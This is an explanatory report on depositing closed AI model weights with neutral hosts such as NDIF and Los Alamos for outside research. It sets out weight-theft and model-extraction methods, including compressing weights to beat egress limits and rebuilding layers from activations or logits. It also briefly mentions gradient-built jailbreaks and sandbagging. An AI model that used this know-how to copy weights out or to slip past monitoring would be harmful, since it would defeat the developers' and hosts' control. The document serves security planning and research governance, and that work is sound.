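# Placing closed AI model weights with a neutral host for outside research

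## What a weight deposit is and what researchers want from it

In a weight deposit, the developer of a closed AI model places a working copy with an outside host, such as a government laboratory or a university computing centre, where researchers can run experiments on it. The researchers take away their results, but the model's weights, the files that make it run, stay with the host. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private and offers the public only a chat page or a programming interface (API). No public facility appears to offer such a deposit to independent researchers, although several institutions already provide parts of this arrangement.

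Outside researchers can query the strongest models but cannot look inside them, and the proposal responds to that gap. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports no closed model whose developer supplies its internal states.

### Weights, activations and inference

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers, and their final values are called weights. Running the trained model is called inference. The computer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that multiply them by the weights. The model then produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The intermediate numbers that the layers produce, called activations,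 change with every input, while the weights stay the same.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes. That fits on a portable disk, and a network link of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about four and a half hours. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights, still considers the size of these files helpful to the defender, because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a site in a given time, takes advantage of the files' size.

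The files are worth protecting because they hold nearly all the value of the training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only suitable hardware and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights, to run a stolen copy. Nobody can then monitor or restrict how it is used.

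### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access by how much of the model it exposes. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. This can include much that paying customers don't get, such as early training snapshots, versions without safety training and the model's raw written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each token or some activations, and lets the evaluator train the model further on chosen data. White-box access lets the evaluator read and change the internals at will.

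The same paper combines model access with information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Its taxonomy classes viewing activations as grey-box access, but the middle level, AL2, leaves it out and stops at fine-tuning, sampling controls, probabilities and safety filter responses. This matters for a deposit because researchers who want activations have to ask for AL3. Charnock and colleagues think developers can provide AL2 today, but as of January 2026 outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model.

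Outside evaluators also have little time. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Keeping a copy of the weights at a host would ease this constraint, because research there would not have to fit into the days before a launch.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence institute RUSI, adopts the same three levels but separates reading the internals from writing to them. A host would need that distinction because anyone who can read the internals may leak the model, and anyone who can also write to them may leave an altered copy for the next user.

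### The research that needs internals

The argument for deeper access predates this taxonomy. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety papers and interviewed twelve researchers about the access they needed. Most evaluations could be done by sampling a model's answers. Interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, required the most access, and one interviewee said "you'd need everything". In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues went further in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Hurel and colleagues summarise that paper as arguing that explanations based only on inputs and outputs can misidentify what causes a model's behaviour.

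Four kinds of work account for most of the demand.

- **Finding internal features.** The researcher runs many inputs, records the activations, and looks for a pattern that accompanies some concept, such as honesty. A small classifier trained on the recordings (a probe) can then flag the pattern in new cases. Charnock and colleagues mention probes as a possible way to catch sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability on a test.
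- **Editing activations.** A pattern that accompanies a behaviour need not cause it. To find out, the researcher changes activations in the middle of a run and watches the output. In one method, causal tracing, the researcher corrupts the input so that the right answer disappears, then restores the original activations one location at a time. A location that brings the answer back probably carried the relevant information.
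- **Computing gradients.** A gradient gives, for each number in the model or its input, how much a small change would raise or lower a chosen score. If the score is the probability of a forbidden answer, the gradient shows which changes to the prompt make that answer likelier, and repeating the step produces an attack with far less guesswork.
- **Fine-tuning.** This is further training on selected examples. A researcher can train away a model's refusals and test whether a dangerous ability lay behind them. Some developers already sell a basic form through their APIs. Control over the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is much rarer. Every run also creates a new set of weights that the host has to guard.

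As evidence that such access is useful, Charnock and colleagues cite several studies in which white-box methods exposed harmful behaviour that ordinary testing missed. All of these studies used open models, so nobody has yet needed a deposit to use the methods. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought interpretability was too immature in 2023 to support confident claims about safety. The API that Bucknall and Trager recommended gave no access to model internals, partly for that reason and partly because internals are so sensitive.

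The best counterargument, that some research needs closed models, also comes from the interviews. One researcher wanted to study how models handle variable binding, where a user assigns names such as x and y to things and then refers to them by those names. GPT-4 did this easily, but the large open models of the time struggled, so there was little worth studying in them on this question. Open models have improved a great deal since, but the same problem arises whenever the best closed models can do something that open ones cannot.

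A weight deposit mainly serves people who want to study a model rather than use it for other work. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, argues that outside safety groups need the developers' best models to do work on their own projects. A commenter replied that studying a model requires different things, above all fine-tuning and access to internals.

### What a deposit is not

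An ordinary API leaves the weights on the developer's servers. The developer decides what to expose, sees the requests and can change or retire the model. An API could technically return activations or gradients, so white-box research doesn't require a deposit. But a deposit could make that research more independent of the developer, because the host would schedule the experiments and a contract could keep one version available after the developer had switched to a newer one. The drawback is that a second copy of the weights would have to be kept at another site.

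A weight deposit differs from software escrow because the deposited model has to run every day, with its weights loaded in memory and outside researchers' code working on them. SCL's *Software Escrow* describes a three-party agreement under which an escrow agent releases a supplier's software to the customer when agreed conditions are met. Escode's *What is Software Escrow*, a vendor's own account, extends the service to model weights, so that a customer can keep an AI system running if its supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting it. The escrowed copy can stay sealed and offline until it is released.

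Open release gives researchers the most access, since anyone can download the weights, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists independent audits and replication among the benefits. But the developer cannot take the files back, and a licence is weak protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, points to the alleged military use of Meta's open models against the company's terms. For the riskiest models, it suggests either downloads for vetted researchers or sandboxes where people work without access to the raw weights. A deposit is closer to the sandbox. It also resembles the "clean rooms" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which are isolated environments for analysing sensitive material with less risk of exposure.

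The US National Deep Inference Fabric already provides the research part of a deposit for open models by running remote experiments on their internals. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) names the lack of access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation.

### Where the idea comes from

Shevlane (2022) first clearly outlined the idea in *Structured Access*. He describes a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, and says a developer can share the tool while withholding the information. For example, an outside researcher could upload a program that carries out an interpretability analysis, and the developer could run it on the model and send back the findings. Shevlane left open how deep such an analysis could go before it revealed enough to rebuild the model.

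Shevlane then proposed a central hub, a "GitHub for structured access", which would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could do what with them. The motive differed somewhat from today's, because Shevlane had in mind academic laboratories and other small developers that could not afford to build controlled access themselves. The hub would also partly address the objection, which Shevlane took seriously, that structured access concentrates power in the companies that grant it.

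Later proposals moved towards research, though they focused more on who should decide about access than on where the weights should be held. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, also from 2022, suggested special logins for researchers and a neutral third party to rule on permitted uses. Bucknall and Trager suggested a trusted independent organisation that might mediate or even host joint safety research, but warned that it could breach competition law or entrench the leading firms. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) asked policymakers to create an independently mediated access programme. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) still listed third-party access to models and shared model governance as unsolved.

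### Security levels and protected hardware

RAND's scale rates how well any holder of weights protects them. Each level includes the security measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Skilled individuals, capable groups making a moderate effort |
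| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The few operations that the strongest states put first |

SL3 is the first security level designed to protect against insiders, meaning people with legitimate access who could leak or steal the weights. Visiting researchers would be insiders, so a host that admits them needs at least SL3. At that level, authorised people reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds limits on output that the hardware enforces. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

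The experts behind the scale disagreed on two matters that would affect a host's daily operations. Some wanted to keep the number of people with access to the weights in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on output extremely useful, while others expected them to hinder legitimate users without stopping thieves.

RAND's experts agreed much more about confidential computing, which relies on two hardware technologies. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor whose contents are meant to be unreadable even to the machine's operator. Data stays encrypted outside it, so an administrator who copies the memory should get only encrypted data. Attestation is a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software, and in some designs the weights, it is running. In a deposit, the developer could send encrypted weights,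 check the attestation against a program it had approved, and release the key only if they matched. The experts saw this as a major improvement, though not ready for production in mid-2024.

Neither technology stops a leak through the permitted outputs, so the access researchers want conflicts with the secrecy the developer wants. Bucknall and Trager warn that anyone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, where x is a list of d input numbers, y is the list of outputs and W holds the weights. If someone records d linearly independent inputs as the columns of a matrix X, and the matching outputs as the columns of Y, then W = YX⁻¹ gives every weight in the layer. Since Y contains as many numbers as W, this method moves at least as much data as copying the layer directly. An egress limit slows both, but it equally slows an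 honest researcher who records activations in bulk. Smaller secrets can leak through far less data. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities alone can expose details of a model's architecture.

### Questions a deposit must answer

RAND warns that thieves can get round an otherwise strong defence by stealing a less secure copy of the weights, and it recommends keeping all copies on a small number of controlled systems. A deposit goes against that advice because it creates another copy at the host. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* thinks a developer could admit outsiders with little extra risk if there were, say, one for every five employees with access. That estimate is for access through APIs, whereas a deposit also adds risks from the host's staff, suppliers and buildings.

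**Who can compel its use?** Compulsion here means a government using legal power to make a developer or host hand over, run, change or withdraw a model. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and concedes that protecting models is much harder for organisations in countries whose intelligence services have a record of operating against domestic targets. If a government hosts the model, it may not need to break in to obtain it.

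A deposited copy may not match the deployed model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly during a 20-day evaluation before release. The product people use also has instructions and filters that a copy of the weights lacks. The forum post estimates that public models will probably trail the best internal ones by three to six months, so even a faithful copy of the public model may miss what matters most.

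A weight deposit raises the question of who owns what researchers take away from the host. Activations, fine-tuned versions and published findings can all contain a developer's secrets, and a researcher who works on several companies' models can carry those secrets in memory. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, lists copyright and contract claims against researchers among the main risks of outside access.

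*Position* (2025) proposes that developers release small "analog" versions of their frontier models, citing evidence that findings transfer reliably from one model size to another. If they do, outsiders could learn most of what they need from a model that would be much less dangerous if it leaked. But abilities that appear only in the largest models came up in seven of Bucknall and Trager's twelve interviews. Researchers can't study those abilities in a small analog, so the case for a deposit depends heavily on how many of the important safety questions concern them.

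## The National Deep Inference Fabric: from open models to closed ones

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps large AI models loaded on shared computers, where outside researchers can run experiments on the models' internals. Every model it hosts is open, so a thief would gain nothing by taking one. Whether it could also host a closed model depends mainly on how much information users could extract, and on how much useful research they could still do if the host limited that.

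### The service in 2026

A team at Northeastern University in Boston builds NDIF under the computer scientist David Bau. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois supplies the machines, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the project. In 2024, NSF announced a $9 million grant, which it releases in stages. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a listing of federal award data, puts the amount committed by August 2025 at $6.19 million, up from $1.61 million at the start. The award ends in April 2028, so a developer depositing a model for longer would want to know who would guard it afterward.

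The experiments run on Delta, an NCSA supercomputer. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it provides two kinds of Nvidia processor, H200s and A40s. A third-party copy of NDIF's home page from mid-2026 lists one machine with eight H200s and six with four A40s each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the largest machine has about 1.1 terabytes, enough for DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model with 671 billion weights, at one byte per weight. A closed model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would not fit, so it would need new hardware.

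NDIF's *Get Started* page lists several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 as well as DeepSeek-R1 models. Its home page also lists a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and NDIF offers to load other open models on demand. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so the best-known models on the list are old by the standards of the field.

Access is free for educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. In October 2025, NDIF (2025) opened a public test of Workbench, a web page for people who prefer not to write code. On its home page, NDIF claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations, but neither figure measures how many people run experiments or how often.

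No developer appears to have added a closed model to NDIF or promised to add one. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* (2024) mentioned industry partners at the launch, but *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract, still describes a service for open-source networks. The federal award covers experiments on "open AI systems", so hosting a closed model might need the funder's agreement as well as the developer's.

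### One experiment, from laptop to server

Researchers write their experiments in NNsight, a free Python library. In one example from *NNsight and NDIF*, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B two unfinished sentences, one about the city where the Louvre stands and one about the city where the Colosseum stands. The researcher suspects that the layer 5 activations at the last token of each monument's name carry the information that leads the model to the right city. To test this, the researcher copies the Colosseum's activations over the Louvre's and checks the model's answer.

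The work starts on the researcher's own computer. NNsight downloads a skeleton of the model from Hugging Face, the website where developers publish open models. This skeleton, or "meta" model, has the name and shape of every part but none of the weights. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that make the swap and keep the final output. NNsight records these steps, without running them yet, as an intervention graph, which lists each operation and its inputs.

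Two kinds of link connect the graph to the model's calculation. A getter takes a value out of the model, here the Colosseum activations, and passes it to the researcher's operations. A setter puts a value back into the model, here on top of the Louvre activations. The links must not form a loop, so a setter cannot change anything the model has to compute before the getter can read its value.

The researcher adds the instruction `remote=True`, and NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. The server puts it in a queue and passes it to a machine that already has Llama in memory. NDIF splits a very large model across several processors, each of which receives the whole graph. The model runs normally as far as layer 5, where NDIF makes the swap, and the later layers work on the altered numbers. The model now completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris", which is good evidence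 that those activations carry the information.

The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked with `.save()`. The example saves the model's whole output, a score for each of about 128,000 tokens at every position in both sentences, which comes to roughly 5 megabytes. The researcher could instead have picked the top-scoring token on the server and downloaded a single word. Downloading less is a convenience with an open model, but with a closed one it affects how strict an egress limit researchers could work under.

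NNsight has changed since the paper. According to *nnsight* on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, researchers using the November 2026 release write ordinary Python code that works with any of a model's internal values. This code runs in worker threads, which wait until the model produces the required value, according to an earlier PyPI page for version 0.6.2.

The change makes little difference to someone studying Llama, but it would matter to anyone hosting closed weights. *NNsight and NDIF* contrasted its graphs with Garçon, an internal Anthropic tool that let staff run arbitrary code on a model. Sharing one copy of a model was unsafe under Garçon, so each user needed a separate copy. A host can check a graph much more easily than ordinary Python, because the graph consists of known operations from PyTorch, the standard library for neural networks.

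### The survey and speed tests behind NDIF

NDIF's founders argued that researchers were neglecting the strongest models even when they could download them. For *NNsight and NDIF*, they recorded the largest model in each of 184 papers on the internals of open models, drawn from the references of one survey article. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The median openly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

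These figures describe the field as it was in 2024, and the references of one survey article are not a random sample. They still matter to the case for a deposit, because the paper attributes part of the gap to engineering. Just loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of processor memory, spread over several machines. A host that guarded closed weights but lacked the processors and staff to run them would not help much. A sceptic could argue that many researchers may have used small models because they were good enough for their questions, so fewer people may need a deposit than its supporters think.

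The speed tests compared NDIF with a dedicated machine that has to load the model first. They ran a swap like the one above on 32 examples.

| Model | Loading, dedicated machine | Loading, NDIF | Experiment, dedicated machine | Experiment, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

NDIF keeps its models in memory, which saved loading time, but the experiments themselves took slightly longer. When the team simulated up to 100 simultaneous users on the 8B model, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled one request at a time.

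A comparison with Petals, which spreads a model over many users' computers, is more relevant to closed models. To edit activations in Petals, a researcher downloads them, changes them and sends them back. NDIF was much faster at such experiments because it edits the activations where the model runs and returns only the result. The NDIF team chose this design for speed, but it also keeps most of the data at the host, which an egress limit depends on.

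### Bau's plan for closed models

In a three-page memo from July 2024, *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) explained how the service might extend to closed models. Bau presented remote access to internals as a middle course between closed models, which outsiders cannot examine, and open ones, which nobody can withdraw after release. Stability AI, for example, had no practical way to recall its image generator, Stable Diffusion, after people used it to make sexual abuse material.

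In the memo, Bau proposes several providers that share a common interface, rather than a single national host. Some would protect closed models against theft by technical means, and some would be disinterested third parties. NSF's service would be the first neutral host and a pilot for later commercial or regulatory services.

Neutrality was meant to reassure model developers, who worry about their secrets, and companies that build applications, which do not want to give their fine-tuning data to a model developer that may compete with them. A host that sells neither models nor applications has no commercial reason to exploit what it sees. That is an advantage over a rival's data centre, but it does not make the host any better at keeping intruders out.

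One benefit Bau claimed was that providers could update models automatically when somebody found a new risk. Such updates would get in the way of research, because researchers who want to repeat an experiment need the old version unchanged. A deposit agreement would therefore have to specify when a safety update may replace the old version.

Bau relied on egress limits and contracts that forbid extracting the weights to protect against theft. The memo argues that NNsight users can do the full range of legitimate work inside NDIF with very small downloads. A provider could therefore set the limit so low that copying a very large model would take all the users' combined bandwidth for "many months or years", and a watchful provider would notice the copying.

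### What an egress limit achieves

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the reasoning behind such limits. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in. This holds only if the limit covers every way out, including disks carried out by hand.

Suppose a host limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day in total. Copying the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model would take 200 days. But a thief could reduce the weights to 4 bits each, which would shrink the model to 500 gigabytes and the copying time to 50 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) concluded that thieves willing to retrain the model afterwards could compress it 16 to 100 times, although the paper's full tests used only small open models. Copying a model compressed that much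 would take between two and thirteen days at this limit.

Slowing a theft helps only if someone is monitoring for it. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, so the thief's chance of finishing a theft that takes T days is (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a thief who needs 200 days succeeds about 13% of the time, compared with about 60% for a thief who needs 50 days and 98% for one who needs two. Bau's "many months or years" therefore depends on a much tighter limit than 10 gigabytes a day. If a thief can compress the weights 100 times, the host has to cut the limit to 100 megabytes a day to make the theft take 200 days again.

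The limit also has to apply to the host as a whole. If 100 researchers each had their own 10-gigabyte allowance, a thief who controlled all the accounts could take the entire 4-bit copy in half a day.

Could anyone do research within 100 megabytes a day? Take a model in which each layer produces 16,384 numbers per token, at two bytes each. The activations of one layer for one token then take up about 33 kilobytes. The whole facility could send out such activations for about 3,000 tokens a day, which is a few pages of text. That rules out collecting activations in bulk and analysing them at home. (Even at 10 gigabytes a day, the host could release only about 300,000 tokens' worth from one layer.)

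Finished results are much smaller. A simple probe for one layer has about as many numbers as the activations for one token, so it also takes about 33 kilobytes, and the same limit would let researchers download 3,000 a day. A prompt that defeats a model's safety training is a line of text. *NNsight and NDIF* includes code for training a probe and a small fine-tuning add-on entirely on the server. Bau's claim that legitimate work needs few downloads is therefore plausible, as long as researchers do all their analysis at the host. They could no longer save everything and look through it later. The host would have to provide storage and processors for the analysis as well as for the model.

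Ordinary text takes up even less of the allowance. Rinberg and colleagues compressed text written by language models to about 9% of its size without loss. They suggest that a data centre could set stricter limits by compressing its output, since weights are generally harder to compress than text. In their most extreme design, the strongest model answers only yes or no to questions from a weaker one, which then writes the reply. They tested this on problems that only the stronger model could solve. With ten yes-or-no answers, the weaker model solved 23% to 72% of these problems on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. A good part of that gain came from the weaker model thinking again. On one set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23% with the stronger model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions.

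This would protect weights on a server that only answers queries, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs activations. Rinberg and colleagues also warn that anyone with access to a model could use the same compression to extract more proprietary information per bit. An egress limit slows the copying of large files but does almost nothing to protect a secret short enough to fit in a sentence.

### What would have to change for closed weights

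NDIF's users work with a copy of the weights rather than the shared original. This prevents one researcher from damaging the model for the next, but it does not keep the weights secret. The project page for *NNsight and NDIF* lists model parameters, which include the weights, among the things users can access. A host of closed models would have to stop users from saving the weights. Researchers who study the weights themselves could still analyze them on the server and take away a summary.

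Such a ban would be hard to enforce by inspecting outputs, because a researcher can transform the weights before saving them, and the resulting file may look just like a file of activations. The host can require small, standard kinds of result, such as a score, a chart or a probe of fixed size, and have staff review anything larger. For everything else, a cap on total volume is the most dependable limit.

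NNsight needs the names and shapes of a model's parts before a researcher can write any code. These are public for Llama, but downloading them for a closed model would reveal a trade secret, since OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld even the model's size. A host could show only generic labels, such as "output of layer 12", but researchers would still see how many numbers each layer produces, and they need some idea of the structure to know where to look.

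Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that an outsider can recover part of a model from its answers to ordinary queries. The last layer of a language model turns a fairly short list of numbers into a much longer one, with a score for every token. The long lists therefore follow a pattern, and from enough of them an outsider can work out the length of the short list, which is the model's width, and then reconstruct the last layer, up to a change of coordinates.

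"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. The attack also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive.

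The last layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues explain that older methods of extracting whole networks do not work on commercial models, partly because a commercial API accepts only tokens and returns outputs at limited precision. A white-box host would remove both obstacles, because setters let a researcher put chosen numbers into any layer and getters return the exact result. Charnock and colleagues rate white-box access as the greatest security risk, citing earlier work that recovered internal parameters, embedding layers or even weights from various models. They consider the risk lower if the researcher works through an API or on the developer's premises.

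The host of a deposit has fewer defenses than OpenAI and Google, which could show customers less, because a deposit exists to give researchers more access. The egress limit still makes it slow to rebuild the full weights, since the reconstruction also has to be sent out under that limit. It cannot protect the width or the number of layers, which take up only a few bytes. A developer that deposits a model should assume that the researchers will learn its architecture, and rely on vetting and contracts to stop them from passing it on.

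If researchers write ordinary Python, their programs run next to a process that has the weights in memory. A closed host could go back to graphs of approved operations, which would limit what researchers can express. Or it could run their code in a separate, locked-down process that receives activations but cannot read the model's memory. Separating the processes would slow down experiments that exchange a lot of data with the model, and the barrier would become an obvious target for attack.

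**The site and its users.** NDIF lets the provider of a model decide who may use the model, which the provider can do by restricting the download on Hugging Face. For closed weights, somebody would have to vet each researcher and keep records of each experiment. NDIF runs on Delta, a shared academic supercomputer, and attackers have broken into such systems before. It also takes requests over the internet, which is far from the isolation that SL5 calls for. Moving the software to a better-protected site would be easier than securing a general-purpose supercomputer, and Bau's idea of several providers allows for such a move.

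### Company-run access and retired models

NDIF's developers think a closed model can stay with the company that owns it. *NNsight and NDIF* argues that companies could support the system while keeping their weights secret, and encourages them to build it into their products. The server software is free, so a company could run it on its own machines and give outside researchers the same interface that NDIF offers for Llama. The engineering seems manageable, since Anthropic had a comparable tool, Garçon, for its own staff by 2021.

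This option avoids the main new risk of a deposit, which is a second copy of the weights. Most of the technical changes above would still be necessary, because outsiders could learn the same things through the same interface. The developer would also keep control over access, so a neutral host is worth its extra risk only where that control is a problem. Examples are research that could embarrass the developer, comparisons between competing companies' models, and work on models the developer no longer wants to run.

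The last of these suggests starting cautiously, by depositing retired models first. Lewis Ho and colleagues had already proposed an international safety project with access to advanced models in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), and using retired models would make such a project less risky. The files should also be available. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But the commitment covers only storage and gives outsiders no access to the internals.

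A retired model earns its developer little or nothing, and a leak would do less harm if comparable models were already publicly available. Many published findings concern closed models that their developers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat the experiments, and open models are no substitute. If developers deposited the withdrawn models, researchers could check those findings, look inside the models for explanations, and follow how one company's models changed from one generation to the next.

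But old weights can still contain current secrets, because a successor may share the retired model's architecture or training methods. Attacks developed with full access to the old model may also work on the new one, especially if the company trained both to refuse requests in similar ways. Retirement doesn't reliably indicate that a model is safe to release to a host, so developers would have to judge each model separately.

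A closed model's research value also falls as it ages. By the time a company retires a model, open models may have matched its abilities, and researchers could study those on NDIF without any of the restrictions. A retired model is therefore more useful for testing the host than for learning about current AI. Hosting one would show whether a developer and a host can agree on a contract, whether researchers can work within a strict egress limit, and whether anyone notices when a tester tries to smuggle data out.

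The best candidate for that trial would be a model whose architecture is outdated but whose training methods are still in use. A leak of its design would do little harm, and findings about it might apply to newer models. Only the developer knows which of its models fit.

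## OpenAI's models on the Los Alamos supercomputer

In 2025 OpenAI placed a copy of o3, one of its closed models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos belongs to the US Department of Energy and designs nuclear weapons. The arrangement is the closest existing case to a weight deposit, because a public institution runs closed weights on its own machine. But OpenAI supplied o3 for the laboratory's own work, not for outside researchers to study.

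### From agreement to delivery

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January 2025 in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. The company would install o1 or another of its o-series models, which reason at length before answering. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore in California and Sandia in Albuquerque would share it. The three laboratories look after the US nuclear arsenal for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department. OpenAI listed uses from materials science to nuclear security. For the nuclear work, it promised a selective review of use cases and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances.

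OpenAI wrote that it would work with Microsoft, its preferred partner for computing infrastructure, while Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that both companies would deploy the model. Neither account makes clear whether Microsoft's staff would handle the weights. A depositor would want to know, because every company that handles the files adds people with inside access.

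Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added in its own announcement that it would move Venado to a classified network. The weights arrived in May. An OpenAI representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security, according to *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote for Vox after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. OpenAI had released o3 to the public only in April, so the model was nearly current when Los Alamos received it, within about four months of the agreement.

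On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 and had moved to the classified network "earlier this year". NNSA (2025) published almost the same text but mentioned only "o-series" models. Vox dates the move to August and reports that staff had already used the model for many kinds of science by then. If Vox is right, the weights may have spent up to three months on an unclassified network. A deposit contract could prevent this by requiring the host to finish isolating its system before the weights are delivered.

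Venado is far larger than NDIF's machines. It has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with at least 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so 21 of them could hold a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each. Serving many users takes more chips. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand for o3 was overwhelming from the start.

### Who can reach the weights

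Staff at the three laboratories have black-box access to o3. They type questions and read answers on their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. Whether anyone there can do more is not public. When OpenAI, Los Alamos and NNSA announced the deployment, they did not say who can open the weight files, whether anyone outside OpenAI can read activations, or whether staff may fine-tune the model. They also did not say how long the laboratory may keep its copy or who would destroy it afterwards.

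Some Los Alamos employees can probably copy the weights, unless OpenAI used a trusted execution environment or had only its own cleared staff administer the system. OpenAI may have accepted that risk because people who run classified machines hold clearances and already guard nuclear secrets. A university host could not offer the same assurance, so a developer would have more reason to demand hardware protection from it.

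The laboratory's computers have no link to the wider internet, which acts as a very strict egress limit. But someone could still carry the weights out on portable disks, since the briefcases show that o3 is small enough to carry by hand. Guards and searches have to prevent that. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, warns that such partnerships also give attackers more targets.

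The laboratory also has to keep secrets from OpenAI. Questions put to the models on Venado may contain weapons data, so only OpenAI employees with clearances could read them, if anyone there can. Independent researchers would like a host to keep their experiments private from the developer too. But the developer could then no longer monitor for misuse, so the host would have to do it.

### Newer models and other developers

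In December 2025 OpenAI and the Energy Department signed a memorandum that lets them share information and work out further agreements. OpenAI wrote in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* that it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, without naming them. Los Alamos National Laboratory has since reported growing use of the models, in a story marking one year of the partnership. In an August 2026 fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, the laboratory also proposes building frontier-class models from its experimental data, including data from weapons tests.

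At least one newer OpenAI model has reached the government through a cloud service instead. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that GPT-5.6 became available for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2026. Cloud customers get a new model as soon as the developer makes it available, but an isolated machine keeps its existing copy until someone delivers another. Researchers who want to study the latest model would therefore depend on the host to negotiate each delivery.

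Anthropic's models have also been used in the weapons laboratories. From April 2024, NNSA specialists red-teamed Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). This project is closer than Venado to the purpose of a deposit because the specialists were studying the model itself, but they worked for the government and with the developer.

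Livermore later made Claude available to the whole laboratory, as Washington Technology reported in *Anthropic's Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025). Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) that by March 2026 the Energy Department was reviewing every use of Anthropic's technology, because the president had ordered agencies to stop working with the company.

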